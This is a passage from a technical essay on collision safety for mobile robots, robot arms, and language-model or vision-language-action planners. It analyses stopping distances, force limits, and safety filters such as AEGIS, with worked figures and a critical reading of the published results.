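Here A is the robot's maximum acceleration and ε is the longest time between two control decisions. If A is zero, the formula gives the stopping distance above, with ε in place of ρ. The extra terms account for a robot that is speeding up when the obstacle appears, because it keeps accelerating until the next decision and then has to brake from a higher speed. If the delivery robot can accelerate at 1 m/s², it needs 1.28 metres instead of 1.05. The simple formula is therefore slightly unsafe for a robot that hasn't reached its top speed, and this easily made mistake is hard to find by testing.

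The proof shows that every pass through the control loop keeps the distance to the obstacle greater than v²/(2b), the distance the robot needs to brake. This holds wherever the obstacle is and whichever arc the robot chooses, regardless of which program proposed the arc. Mitsch and colleagues point out that other planners can use the result if software checks their decisions against the same condition while the robot runs. Premise 2 requires this when the planner is learned.

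When obstacles can move, the safety guarantee has to be weaker, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove *passive safety*, which means that the robot touches nothing while it is moving. The required distance now includes how far the obstacle can travel before the robot stops. For the delivery robot at constant speed, it is still 2.97 metres.

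Passive safety is less than most people would want from a robot in their kitchen. The researchers say that it lets a robot "go kamikaze" by stopping where someone can no longer avoid it. A robot that brakes to a halt right in front of a running child satisfies passive safety, but the child still falls over it. The fifth premise of the layering argument, that the fallback does no harm, is false in that case.

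A stricter version, *passive friendly safety*, requires the robot to stop early enough for the other party to stop too. Someone who walks at 1.6 m/s, reacts within half a second and slows down at 2 m/s² needs 1.44 metres to stop, which raises the distance at which the robot has to react to 4.41 metres. This also requires the person to be paying attention, which a toddler or an adult with a phone may not be.

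Mitsch and colleagues also show that robots following these rules can still reach waypoints and pass through intersections. They extend the safety proofs to robots whose sensors and motors have limited errors, and to robots whose sensors don't cover every direction.

These results apply to a real robot only if it meets the model's assumptions. Its brakes must always deliver at least b, its control loop must never take longer than ε, and nobody may move faster than the assumed limit. If the limit is 1.6 m/s and a child runs at 3 m/s, the child covers 3.6 metres while the delivery robot stops, instead of the 1.92 metres the model allows for. The model is also flat, so it leaves out the tabletop above the scanner's beam, and the proof doesn't rule out hitting it.

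### RHINO in the museum

Burgard and colleagues ran the robot RHINO in the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days in 1997, which gives some idea of how well this works around the public. RHINO operated for 47 hours and drove 18.6 kilometres. It reached speeds of just over 80 cm/s, but obstacles kept slowing it down, so it averaged only 36.6 cm/s while moving. At that average, it spent about 14 of the 47 hours driving.

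For much of the time, web users chose RHINO's destinations, and they were as unpredictable as a language model would be. More than 2,000 of them could send the robot to exhibits from a fixed list. They knew little about its surroundings, and the pictures they relied on arrived 15 seconds apart. The engineers had little need to worry about this, because the users could choose only the destination and the collision avoidance ran separately on board.

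RHINO had six collisions that its developers knew of, all at low speed and without damage. That is about one every three kilometres, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1.4 to one in 8.5 kilometres. Burgard and colleagues don't say how many of the collisions involved people. They attribute one to a software error in estimating the robot's position, and the others to obstacles missing from the hand-drawn map and to hardware failures, which usually happened because the team hadn't changed the batteries in time.

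In none of the reported causes did a working system with correct information choose the wrong speed or arc. This is encouraging evidence for premise 2, although the developers were judging their own robot, and nobody ran a second robot through the same crowds without collision avoidance for comparison. It is less encouraging for premise 3, which requires the robot to sense correctly whether a primitive's conditions hold.

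RHINO needed the map because its sensors couldn't detect many of the exhibits. Light from the laser scanners went through the glass cases, and the sonar often missed the smooth glass too. Some exhibits stood on metal plates lower than the lowest sensor. So the engineers marked these obstacles on the map by hand, and the software turned them into artificial distance readings, which the dynamic window method used alongside the real ones.

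Those readings are only useful if the robot's estimate of its position is accurate. RHINO kept a probability for each position it might be in, and used the largest distance that had at least a 99% chance of being shorter than the real one. At four decisions a second, it made about 200,000 decisions while driving, so a 1% error rate would mean about 2,000 distances that were too long. Most would have been harmless, because the robot was nowhere near a glass case or because the error was small. But the rule doesn't help when RHINO assigns a high probability to the wrong position. Crowds of visitors also constantly made the position harder to estimate by blocking the sensors, so the software had to filter out readings that didn't fit the map.

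Some visitors tried to defeat RHINO by blocking its path to drive it towards a staircase, or by lining up to look like a wall, but they failed. Others discovered that RHINO blew its horn when somebody stepped in front of it, and kept stepping in its way to hear the horn again. Burgard and colleagues concluded that a robot's safety must not depend on people cooperating, which counts against any guarantee that assumes people will try to avoid the robot.

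A museum robot built today with Nav2 would face the same problem with glass. Its path planner could avoid a glass case that an engineer had drawn on the map. The Collision Monitor bypasses the map and uses only sensor data. This protects the robot from errors in the map, but the monitor would miss the glass case because the sensors don't detect it.

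## Manipulation primitives, where contact is part of the job

RHINO's engineers could treat every contact as a fault. A robot arm can't work that way, because a pick that touches nothing has failed. The software has to permit some contacts and forbid others, and the permitted ones change during a single pick:

| Stage of pick(mug) | What the arm may touch | What the mug may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching towards the mug | Nothing | The table |
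| Closing the fingers | The mug, with the fingers only | The table and the fingers |
| First centimetre of the lift | The mug, with the fingers only | The table and the fingers |
| Carrying | The mug, with the fingers only | The fingers |

The place primitive goes through the same stages in reverse. *Multi-Robot Multi-Goal Motion Planning with Stochastic Skills* (Schnyder, Hartmann and Coros, 2026) plans for several arms that share a workspace, and treats each stage as a separate *mode* with its own collision shapes. During a pick, the mug changes from an obstacle to part of the arm. If the software switches modes too early, it stops avoiding the mug and the arm may knock it over, but switching too late makes it reject every grasp as a collision.

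An arm also has more ways to hit things than a wheeled base does. It takes three numbers to describe where the kitchen robot's base is, two for position and one for heading, and seven to describe the posture of an arm with seven joints. Dividing each number into 100 steps gives a million combinations for the base and 100 trillion for the arm. In any arm posture, the elbow, the forearm or a full mug could hit something even though the hand is clear.

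### Inside a pick primitive

The primitive first has to locate the mug. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) built a kitchen arm that pours and moves food under the direction of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A fixed camera records colour and depth, and a neural network finds the objects. Software then converts their positions into the arm's coordinates and adds a predefined cylinder for each object to a three-dimensional model of the scene. A cylinder fitted to a mug's body leaves out the handle, so the safety margin has to cover it.

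Hong and colleagues calibrated the camera's position to within a centimetre and its angle to within one or two degrees. For a mug 70 centimetres from the camera, a two-degree error shifts the estimated position by 2.4 centimetres. The pick contract for the kitchen robot keeps the arm 3 centimetres from everything else, so this one error could use up most of the margin.

*Inverse kinematics* then finds joint angles that would bring the fingers to the mug, and there is usually more than one solution. Suppose a simple arm has an upper part of 40 centimetres and a forearm of 30, and the mug is 50 centimetres from the shoulder at the same height. These lengths form a right-angled triangle, so the elbow has to bend by 90 degrees, but it can be either 24 centimetres above the line from the shoulder to the mug or 24 centimetres below it. The lower position may well be inside the tabletop, and then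 the primitive must discard that solution even though the hand would be in the right place.

Next, the primitive needs a path from the current posture to the chosen one. Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, explain that the boundary between free and colliding postures typically has no simple formula. Many planners therefore pick postures at random, discard those in which any part of the arm touches an obstacle, and link the rest until a chain connects the start to the goal. The software must also check the links. If it checks one posture for every degree that the shoulder turns, a hand 70 centimetres from the shoulder moves 1.2 centimetres between checks. The software could miss an obstacle as thin as a chopstick in that gap, unless it also requires 3 centimetres of clearance at every checked posture.

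How well the search avoids collisions depends on how accurate its model of the scene is. *ESCAPE* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same engineered planner on 937 simulated reaching problems, first with the exact shapes of the obstacles and then with shapes built from depth data. The arm reached the target without a collision in 76.8% of the problems with exact shapes and 56.5% with shapes from depth data. Some of the failures may be cases where the arm never reached the target, rather than collisions.

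Their own learned policy, which used depth sensors mounted on the arm, succeeded in 83.7% of the problems, so engineers can't assume that the hand-written planner is better in clutter. But the learned policy also collided in about 11% of the problems, and nobody can state a condition under which it wouldn't collide. The comparison also slightly favors the learned policy, because the test counted its contacts as collisions only if they kept the arm from reaching its next commanded position.

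A *guarded move* covers the last few centimetres before the hand touches something it is supposed to touch. The hand advances slowly and halts when the force at the wrist exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water, and the arm takes 10 milliseconds to react. At 2 centimetres per second, the fingers travel another 0.2 millimetres before the arm reacts. If they are pressing on a tabletop that pushes back with 50 newtons per millimetre, the force rises to about 15 newtons. At 25 centimetres per second, it would rise to about 130 newtons, so the guard is of little use unless the approach is slow.

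It doesn't protect light objects either. A 300-gram mug on a smooth table starts to slide at about 1 newton, so the hand could push it over the edge without reaching the threshold.

Once the fingers have closed, the primitive checks that they hold something, for example by measuring the gap between them. It then adds the mug's shape to the model of the arm and plans the lift and the return with the larger shape. If an engineer leaves out the held object's shape, the later checks still run, but they treat the hand as empty. A ladle that sticks out 30 centimetres could then hit a row of glasses on a path that passed every check.

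### Limits on speed, force and pressure

A robot may still collide with something after the path check if someone reaches across the table or if the camera data gave the wrong position for an object. Limits on speed, force and pressure can prevent an injury in such a collision, but not the collision itself.

Suppose the arm and its load act like a mass of 4 kilograms at the hand. At the pick contract's limit of 0.25 m/s, the kinetic energy is

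E = ½mv² = ½ · 4 · 0.25² = 0.125 joules

At about 0.25 m/s, a 4-kilogram moving mass has as much kinetic energy as a 300-gram mug that has fallen 4 centimetres. At 1 m/s it has 2 joules, as much as the mug after falling 68 centimetres. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, while halving the mass only halves it, so limiting speed is more effective than reducing mass.

The force depends on what the arm hits. A simple model treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k, which gives a peak force of

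F = v√(μk), with μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the arm and the body part. Assume a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a hand of 0.6 kilograms that is free to move. At 0.25 m/s the peak force is then about 49 newtons. If the hand lies flat on the table under the gripper, it can't move away, so μ rises to the full 4 kilograms and the force to about 137 newtons. The motors may add to this by continuing to push, and an arm that simply freezes would leave the hand trapped.

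IBF Solutions explains that the current standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, also distinguishes *transient* contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that can move away, from *quasi-static* contact, in which it clamps the body part. The standard limits both force, which usually matters for broad or padded surfaces, and pressure, which matters for sharp edges. A force of 137 newtons over 5 square centimetres of padding produces a pressure of about 27 newtons per square centimetre. If the corner of a baking tray concentrated the same force on a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure would be 50 times as high.

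This gives a learned planner some influence over the bound. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) covers methods for measuring forces and pressures on a real robot, but a measurement taken with a padded gripper is of little use for a robot that later picks up the baking tray. Engineers would have to restrict which objects the pick primitive accepts, or set a speed limit that suits the sharpest of them. A knife or a pan of hot oil also poses semantic hazards, which a force limit doesn't address.

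ISO (2016) restricted ISO/TS 15066 to industrial robots, which ISO 10218 also covers, but noted that its principles could be useful elsewhere. Developers of a kitchen robot can borrow the method, but limits meant for a factory may not protect a toddler. The limits may also change, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists an ISO project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025.

### Testing a model's plan before the arm moves

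A planner that arranges several objects has to choose where each one goes, and a bad choice can block the next grasp. Language models are poor at choosing the coordinates. In *Trust the PRoC3S*, Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had the model leave them unspecified and used a search to find them.

In one example, the robot has to put a green block into a bowl, but an orange block lies on top of it. The model, a version of GPT-4, writes a short program that picks up the green block and places it in the bowl, with an offset of up to 4 centimetres in each direction. The software then tries up to 1,000 sets of offsets and runs each resulting plan in a simulator, which checks that the arm can reach every position, that the gripper hits nothing unexpected, that the grasp holds, and that the block stays where the robot puts it.

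In this case every version fails at the first step, because the gripper hits the orange block. The software reports the collision to the model, which writes a new program that moves the orange block out of the way first. The model gets up to five rounds of this feedback.

PRoC3S completed an average of 73% of runs across ten simulated tasks, against 22% for Code as Policies, which writes a plan without testing it. Without the feedback, PRoC3S completed 46%. Finding a plan took between 20 seconds and 12 minutes on average, depending on the task. The success rates don't measure how many collisions the simulator prevented, since a plan can fail in many other ways.

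The trials on a real arm are more informative about collisions. The arm completed 14 of 20 runs, and in one run the search found no plan. The simulator had approved the plans for the other 19 runs, but three of those runs failed because of a bad grasp and two ended in collisions, one with an object and one with the robot itself. With so few runs, the true collision rate for approved plans could be from about 1% to 33%. Curtis and colleagues attribute most of the failures to differences between the simulator and the real world. The arm also carried out each plan without correction along the way.

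Curtis and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee soundness, so a plan that passes its checks may still break a constraint. For the simulated tasks, they describe the collision check only for the gripper, which would leave out the elbow and the load. Eric Rosen, a researcher outside the project, therefore goes too far when he says in MIT EECS's *Teaching a robot its limits, to complete open-ended tasks safely* that the approach helps to ensure "verifiably safe and correct actions."

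Hong and colleagues give the language model much less freedom. It can name objects and set a few bounded values, such as how far to tilt a cup, but it can't specify a position or a path. Software checks the values and object names in each call, fills in a prepared sequence of movements, and tests the whole motion against the scene model. The arm moves only if the motion causes no collision in the model and every posture is within reach.

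Hong and colleagues ran ten trials on each of four pouring tasks, with contents including water, coffee beans and eggs. The full system succeeded in 72.5% of trials, a hand-written script in 50%, and the same language model in 47.5% when it had to order the steps itself. The script did slightly better than the full system on the easiest task, but in the most cluttered scene it succeeded in only one trial of ten, compared with six for the full system. These results are good evidence for combining a flexible planner with fixed movements. But the researchers never tested the system with only the collision check switched off, so we can't tell from these results how many collisions it prevented.

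Their tests do support a common resting state between primitives. When the arm didn't return to a pre-checked safe pose between risky stages, its success rate fell from 72.5% to 40%. The extra movement evidently helped because it kept the arm out of postures from which it couldn't plan the next step.

In another ten trials, the arm succeeded nine times at moving fruit into a bowl. In the one failure, it collided on the way to the grasp after the software misjudged a position near the edge of the camera's view. The replay can't catch such an error, because it tests the motion against the same wrong position. The system also lacked the feedback during movement that a guarded approach would need.

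### When the primitive is itself learned

Some movements, such as wiping the inside of a cup, are hard to program by hand, so developers train them from demonstrations. Whether engineers can still check the path depends on when the network produces it. *Decompose and Reorganize* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of learned skill. For simple picking and placing, a network outputs the complete path before the arm moves, and software can test that path like any other. For wiping or folding, it uses a *visuomotor policy*, a network that turns camera images into motion commands while the arm moves, so software can't test the complete path in advance.

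Chen and colleagues therefore check the space that the policy is likely to use. They replay the human demonstrations in simulation, divide the workspace into small cubes, and record which cubes the arm or its objects occupy at each moment. Each cube v then gets the distance

D(v) = min over t of min over u in O(t) of ‖u − v‖

where O(t) is the set of cubes occupied at time t. In words, D(v) is the closest that anything came to v during the demonstrations. If an object on the table lies within 3 centimetres of this swept space, the robot may not start the skill. It has to move the object first. In one trial, somebody had left a toy plunger in the middle of the table, and the robot put it aside before wiping the cup.

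They also simulated a task in which a pole blocked the arms. The robot succeeded in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 100% when nothing was in the way. Two learned policies without a planner failed every time. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to collisions caused by noisy or incomplete depth data, so the robot still depended on sensing even with the map. The check is also conservative, since 17 of the 57 obstacle positions it rejected would have caused no collision.

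An unnecessary rejection only wastes time, but it is worse if the policy moves outside the mapped space. Chen and colleagues trained most of their real-world skills on 20 demonstrations each. Even if the policy moved like a 21st demonstration, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of reaching further in a given direction than the other 20. The 3-centimetre margin covers small excursions like this, but Chen and colleagues warn that the map may be inaccurate when the policy drifts.

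Clutter makes this more worrying. On a long real-world task, adding four distracting objects cut the success rate from 50% to zero, and it recovered only after the team trained the skills on cluttered scenes. The researchers don't report whether the arm left its mapped space in those trials. But the drop in success shows that unfamiliar clutter disrupts the policy, and an accurate map matters most on a cluttered table.

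Schnyder and colleagues simulate an uncertain skill many times and check the other arms against where the arm performing it might be at each moment. Unlike a single fixed map, this lets another arm use the space while the first is elsewhere. But the simulator has to reproduce the skill, and for a visuomotor policy it would also have to produce realistic camera images. A hundred runs without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate of about 3%. The method also assumes that the skill itself avoids stationary obstacles, which engineers would need to establish for a learned pick.

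Both methods predict where the policy will move the robot, but neither checks the commands the policy sends once it has started. Safety filters such as AEGIS check those commands while the arm is moving.

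## Safety filters for models that command motion directly

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that sends its own motion commands to the arm doesn't call primitives, so premise 1 of the layering argument no longer holds. Engineers can replace it with a weaker premise, that every command passes through a safety filter before it reaches the motors. Premise 2 then requires that the filter's output not cause a collision while the filter's conditions hold, whatever command it receives. Premise 4 becomes stricter because a filter may have to step in at any moment. A primitive has to leave the robot in a safe state when it ends, but every command the filter lets through must leave at least one safe command for the next moment.

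If these premises and the other two hold, a bad command still can't cause an excluded collision. But a filter excludes less than a fixed set of primitives does. A VLA can attempt any movement the joints allow, and a filter that only keeps the hand away from a wine glass wouldn't stop it from throwing a mug.

### Switching, removing and correcting

Suppose a VLA moves the kitchen robot's hand towards a mug at 0.5 m/s, and a wine glass is in the way. Engineers have three established designs for a safety filter.

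*Simplex*, an architecture from the 1990s, pairs the complicated controller with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. If the simple controller only stops the arm, reacting in 50 milliseconds and braking at 2 m/s², an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 8.75 centimetres before stopping, so the monitor has to switch at least that far from the glass. The self-driving system SafetyNet works similarly, with a rule-based layer that replaces the learned planner's path when a check fails. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. Switching back is awkward because if the VLA regains control as soon as the arm has stopped, it will probably repeat its last command, and the arm may approach the glass and stop over and over.

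*Shielding* removes the unsafe choices and lets the controller pick from the rest. The dynamic window approach does this by discarding speeds from which a robot couldn't stop in time. Shielding suits a controller with a short list of options, but a VLA typically controls the hand with six numbers, three for its movement and three for its rotation. With ten settings for each number, the shield would have to check a million commands many times a second. Many VLAs also output a single command rather than a ranking, which leaves no alternative if the shield removes that command.

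The third design uses a control barrier function to change the VLA's command only as much as safety requires. All the VLA filters described below work this way, including one that its developers call a shield.

### The smallest safe correction

A control barrier function h is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the unsafe region. For the hand and the glass, h can be the gap between them. The filter searches for the command u that is closest to the VLA's command u_VLA without letting the gap shrink too fast:

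minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The hand may therefore approach quickly when it is far away but only slowly when it is close. When h reaches zero, it is not allowed to decrease further, so a hand that starts on the safe side stays there.

If the hand moves straight towards the glass at speed u, the gap shrinks at the same speed, so ḣ = −u. With a rate of 2 per second, α(h) = 2h, and the condition becomes

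u ≤ 2h

When the gap is 10 cm, the filter cuts a command of 0.5 m/s to the limit of 0.2 m/s. At 30 cm the limit is 0.6 m/s, so the same command passes unchanged. If the VLA keeps commanding 0.5 m/s from 10 cm away, the gap shrinks to 1.4 cm after one second and 0.2 cm after two, but never reaches zero.

A real filter updates in steps, not continuously. With an update every 50 milliseconds, each step closes at most a tenth of the remaining gap, so the hand still doesn't touch the glass. With an update every 0.6 seconds, the hand could move 12 centimetres between updates and hit glass that was 10 centimetres away.

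The condition restricts only the part of a movement that closes the gap. A command of 0.5 m/s towards the glass and 0.3 m/s sideways becomes 0.2 m/s towards it and 0.3 m/s sideways, so the hand starts to slide around the glass. This is the main advantage over simply stopping. But if the command points straight at the glass, it has no sideways part, so the hand creeps up to the glass and stays there.

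The filter also has to account for the obstacle's motion. If someone slides the glass towards the hand at 0.3 m/s, the limit at 10 centimetres drops to 0.20 − 0.3 = −0.1 m/s, so the hand must back away. A filter that treats the glass as stationary would still let the hand approach at 0.2 m/s.

Now suppose the glass stands still but is 5 centimetres nearer than the camera data indicate. When the true gap is 10 centimetres, the estimate is 15, and the filter allows 0.30 m/s. When the fingers touch the glass about half a second later, the estimated gap is still 5 centimetres, so the filter allows 0.10 m/s. The h it calculates stays positive throughout.

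Engineers could subtract 5 centimetres from every measured gap. This rules out contact as long as the measurement error never exceeds 5 centimetres, but it also prevents the robot from picking up a mug 3 centimetres from a glass.

### AEGIS and its theorem

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS as the first system to apply control barrier functions to a VLA. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second network locates that object in the image, and the software uses depth data from two viewpoints to build a point cloud of it. The software then removes points outside the workspace, the 20% of remaining points farthest from the cloud's centre, and finally everything except the largest cluster.

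It encloses the remaining points in the smallest possible ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. The filter then solves the above minimisation 20 times a second, with α(h) = 10h. Each solution takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from 16 tasks in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. They added everyday objects as obstacles, either near the target or across the arm's path. This gave 32 scenarios, which they ran 50 times each with varied object positions, for 1,600 episodes in all. The VLA was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In one set of tests the VLA could only change the hand's position, and in the other it could also rotate the hand.

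| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free episodes, translation only | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Collision-free episodes, full motion | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, translation only | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task success, full motion | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Success on long tasks, translation only | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Success on long tasks, full motion | 54.3% | 46.3% |

The filter prevented most collisions, though nearly a third of the episodes with full motion still had a collision. It also raised average success, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked the target. But success fell by 8 percentage points on long tasks with full motion. A collision didn't end an episode, so all the success figures include runs in which the robot hit something.

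Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, assuming that the system has identified the right object and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper. Their software may violate the second assumption when it drops the farthest 20% of the points, which on a mug could well include the handle. The ellipsoid usually extends beyond the remaining points and may cover some of the dropped ones, but this is not guaranteed.

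The theorem also covers only one obstacle and one part of the robot, the gripper. If a vase stands beside the milk carton and the vision-language model names the carton, the gripper may hit the vase, and the elbow may hit either. The theorem proves premise 2 of the layering argument for the gripper, but premise 3, correct sensing, depends entirely on the cameras and networks.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to these gaps: a wrong object, a wrong position, a shape trimmed too far, or contact with an unprotected part of the arm. They don't report how many collisions each caused. They also plot h as the arm approaches an obstacle and present its positive values as evidence that the filter enforces safety. But h was also positive in the 5-centimetre example when the fingers touched the glass, so the plot confirms that the solver works but not that the filter prevents collisions.

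They also ran AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements. They report that π0.5 alone ran into the obstacles and that AEGIS avoided them. The comparison appears in a video rather than a table of rates, so it shows that AEGIS can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

### Movements the model never learned

Hu and colleagues noticed that the arm sometimes avoided the obstacle but still failed the task. The filter might push the hand higher than in almost any training example, and the VLA then behaved erratically.

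*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real arm, using a filter built like AEGIS. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path. Without the filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle in all 20 runs of each task. With the filter it never did, but it completed only 5% of runs of each task, compared with 30% and 45% when it could push through the obstacle. GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, completed 40% of its runs with the filter.

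The researchers then kept each model's 50 ordinary training demonstrations but replaced the other 150 with ones that showed different ways of doing the task. In one version, people steered the arm along curved or shifted paths with nothing in the way. In another, they steered it over or around an obstacle. With the filter on, the two models completed between 65% and 90% of runs, depending on the task and the type of demonstration. With only 50 varied demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed 50–60% of its runs with the sponge.

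Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations that resemble the filtered states more closely than ordinary demonstrations do brings the training data closer to those states. This is nearly true by definition, so the case for varied demonstrations depends on the experiments.

Models trained on varied demonstrations still need the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65% or 80% of runs, depending on the type of demonstration. With unfamiliar obstacle set-ups, the figures fell to 35% or 50%. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark, similarly found that more varied data improves safety but doesn't guarantee it.

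In the main tests, the filtered arm completed 240 runs without a collision. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, this rules out a collision rate above about 1.3% for that set-up. AEGIS did much worse in simulation, probably because its obstacles varied more. Huang and colleagues put an obstacle directly in the path of the gripper, the only part their filter protects.

Another way to keep a VLA in familiar states is *path-consistent braking*, which slows the arm but keeps it on the path the model chose. Huang and colleagues point out that the arm then cannot get around an obstacle on that path.

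A filter that checks only the next command also tends to act late. With AEGIS's rate of 10 per second, the filter does not limit a hand moving at 0.2 m/s until the hand is 2 centimetres from the obstacle. The correction then has to be abrupt, and the hand may get stuck.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, start the correction earlier. π0.5 produces ten future commands at once, by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten rounds. After each round, their software predicts the hand's path and checks the gap at every step j:

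hⱼ ≥ (1 − γ) · hⱼ₋₁

The software uses a γ of 0.9, so the gap may shrink by at most 90% from one step to the next, and it adds a margin of 1 centimetre. If a step breaks the rule, the software makes the smallest change to the ten commands that satisfies it. The next round refines the corrected path, so the model can adapt the rest of the movement and the hand can begin to curve away while the obstacle is still some distance off.

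On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and succeeded in 81.6%, against 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS with translation only. On long tasks, success rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. However, English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS estimated them from camera data. Better information could explain the small difference in collisions, but it is less likely to explain the large gain on long tasks.

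Even with exact positions, 17% of the episodes had a collision. English and colleagues model only the gripper, and their ellipsoids may leave too little clearance around some shapes. Their check also runs inside the process that generates the commands, so engineers who want protection independent of the model would still need a filter on its output.

### Whole arms and moving hazards

Three other filters from 2026 add protection that AEGIS lacks. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard as it moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. KNOWS, from *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), protects only the gripper but updates the position of every object at each step.

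All three groups tested π0.5 on SafeLIBERO or a version of it with moving obstacles, and compared their filter with an earlier one:

| | Collision-free: no filter | Earlier filter | New filter | Task success: no filter | Earlier filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, mostly moving hazards | 34.4% | 64.3% | 72.7% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still obstacles | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
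| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 23.8% | 29.3% | 73.1% | 69.4% | 63.5% | 69.1% |

In the first two rows, the earlier filter is AEGIS. Wilkinson and colleagues gave it the obstacle's correct name, so its vision-language model couldn't misidentify the obstacle. Park and colleagues used a stand-in that got the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The figures in the last row are averages over four groups of tasks.

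The rows aren't comparable because the groups counted collisions differently. Agarwal and Raghunathan, for instance, counted any episode in which the hazard moved more than a millimetre, even if the arm didn't touch it directly.

Wilkinson and colleagues divide the workspace into small cubes, mark the occupied ones, and compute h from Poisson's equation:

∇²h = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

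The solution is positive throughout the free space and falls to zero at each obstacle's surface, like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose obstacles are kept at zero degrees. A single function covers every obstacle the sensors detect, so no model is needed to identify the dangerous one. The filter applies the barrier condition to points spread over the arm and adds points for any object the gripper picks up. Without these added points, the share of collision-free episodes fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

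This protection reduced the number of completed tasks. The VLA sometimes reached for an object that the filter kept it from touching, or needed a long detour that it couldn't plan. The share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions was about the same as for AEGIS (52.1% against 54.4%), but episodes that failed without a collision rose from 18.6% to 39.1%. The extra failures are worth accepting if the robot might otherwise hit a small child, but not if it would only hit a milk carton.

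Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that no camera detected, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in how the simulator handles contact. They also ran the filter on a real arm, with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. They show successful demonstrations but give no table of rates.

Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests help separate the causes of the collisions that AEGIS didn't prevent. With still hazards, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper cut the share of episodes with a collision from 31.3% to 25.2%. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator cut it further, to 14.4%. Better sensing therefore helps considerably, but it doesn't prevent every collision. The upper arm was still unprotected, and the filter could only approximate how the joints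 would carry out each command.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also deliberately shifted the estimated position of a stationary hazard. The filter kept 92% of its benefit with a shift of 2.5 centimetres and 73% with a shift of 5 centimetres. It kept only 28% when the hazard itself moved 5 centimetres after the filter had located it. Even without a deliberate shift, the estimated position was typically off by about 2 centimetres.

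On a small physical arm, the filter reduced the number of episodes with hazard contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. This result is encouraging, but with so few episodes the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

If no command satisfies all five conditions, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter logs the problem and sends the VLA's original command to the arm. The filter therefore gives no protection in the tightest spots, where the arm probably needs it most. For this reason, the researchers treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. In the same situation, KNOWS stops the arm, which is the better default unless something is moving towards it.

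### Reading the target from the model

A filter has to let the robot touch its target, so it needs a way to identify that object. Park and colleagues do this using the VLA's *attention heads*, components that give different weights to different parts of the image. They found one head in π0.5 that concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. KNOWS adds up that head's weights for each object over the last few images and removes the object with the highest total from the list of obstacles. If no object has a clear lead, all of them stay on the list.

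Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds because the model has already done most of the calculation. With object tracking and the filter, each step takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available.

When obstacles moved, KNOWS had collisions in 27% of episodes, compared with 71% for the stand-in that Park and colleagues used instead of AEGIS itself. They describe this as a reduction of 43%, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. When obstacles stood still, KNOWS did slightly worse than the stand-in, with collisions in 27% of episodes compared with 21%. Park and colleagues call their version of h a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

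The larger problem is that KNOWS relies on evidence from the planner. If the VLA mistakes the wine glass for the mug, the attention head will probably concentrate on the glass too, and the filter will remove the glass from its list of obstacles as the hand reaches for it.

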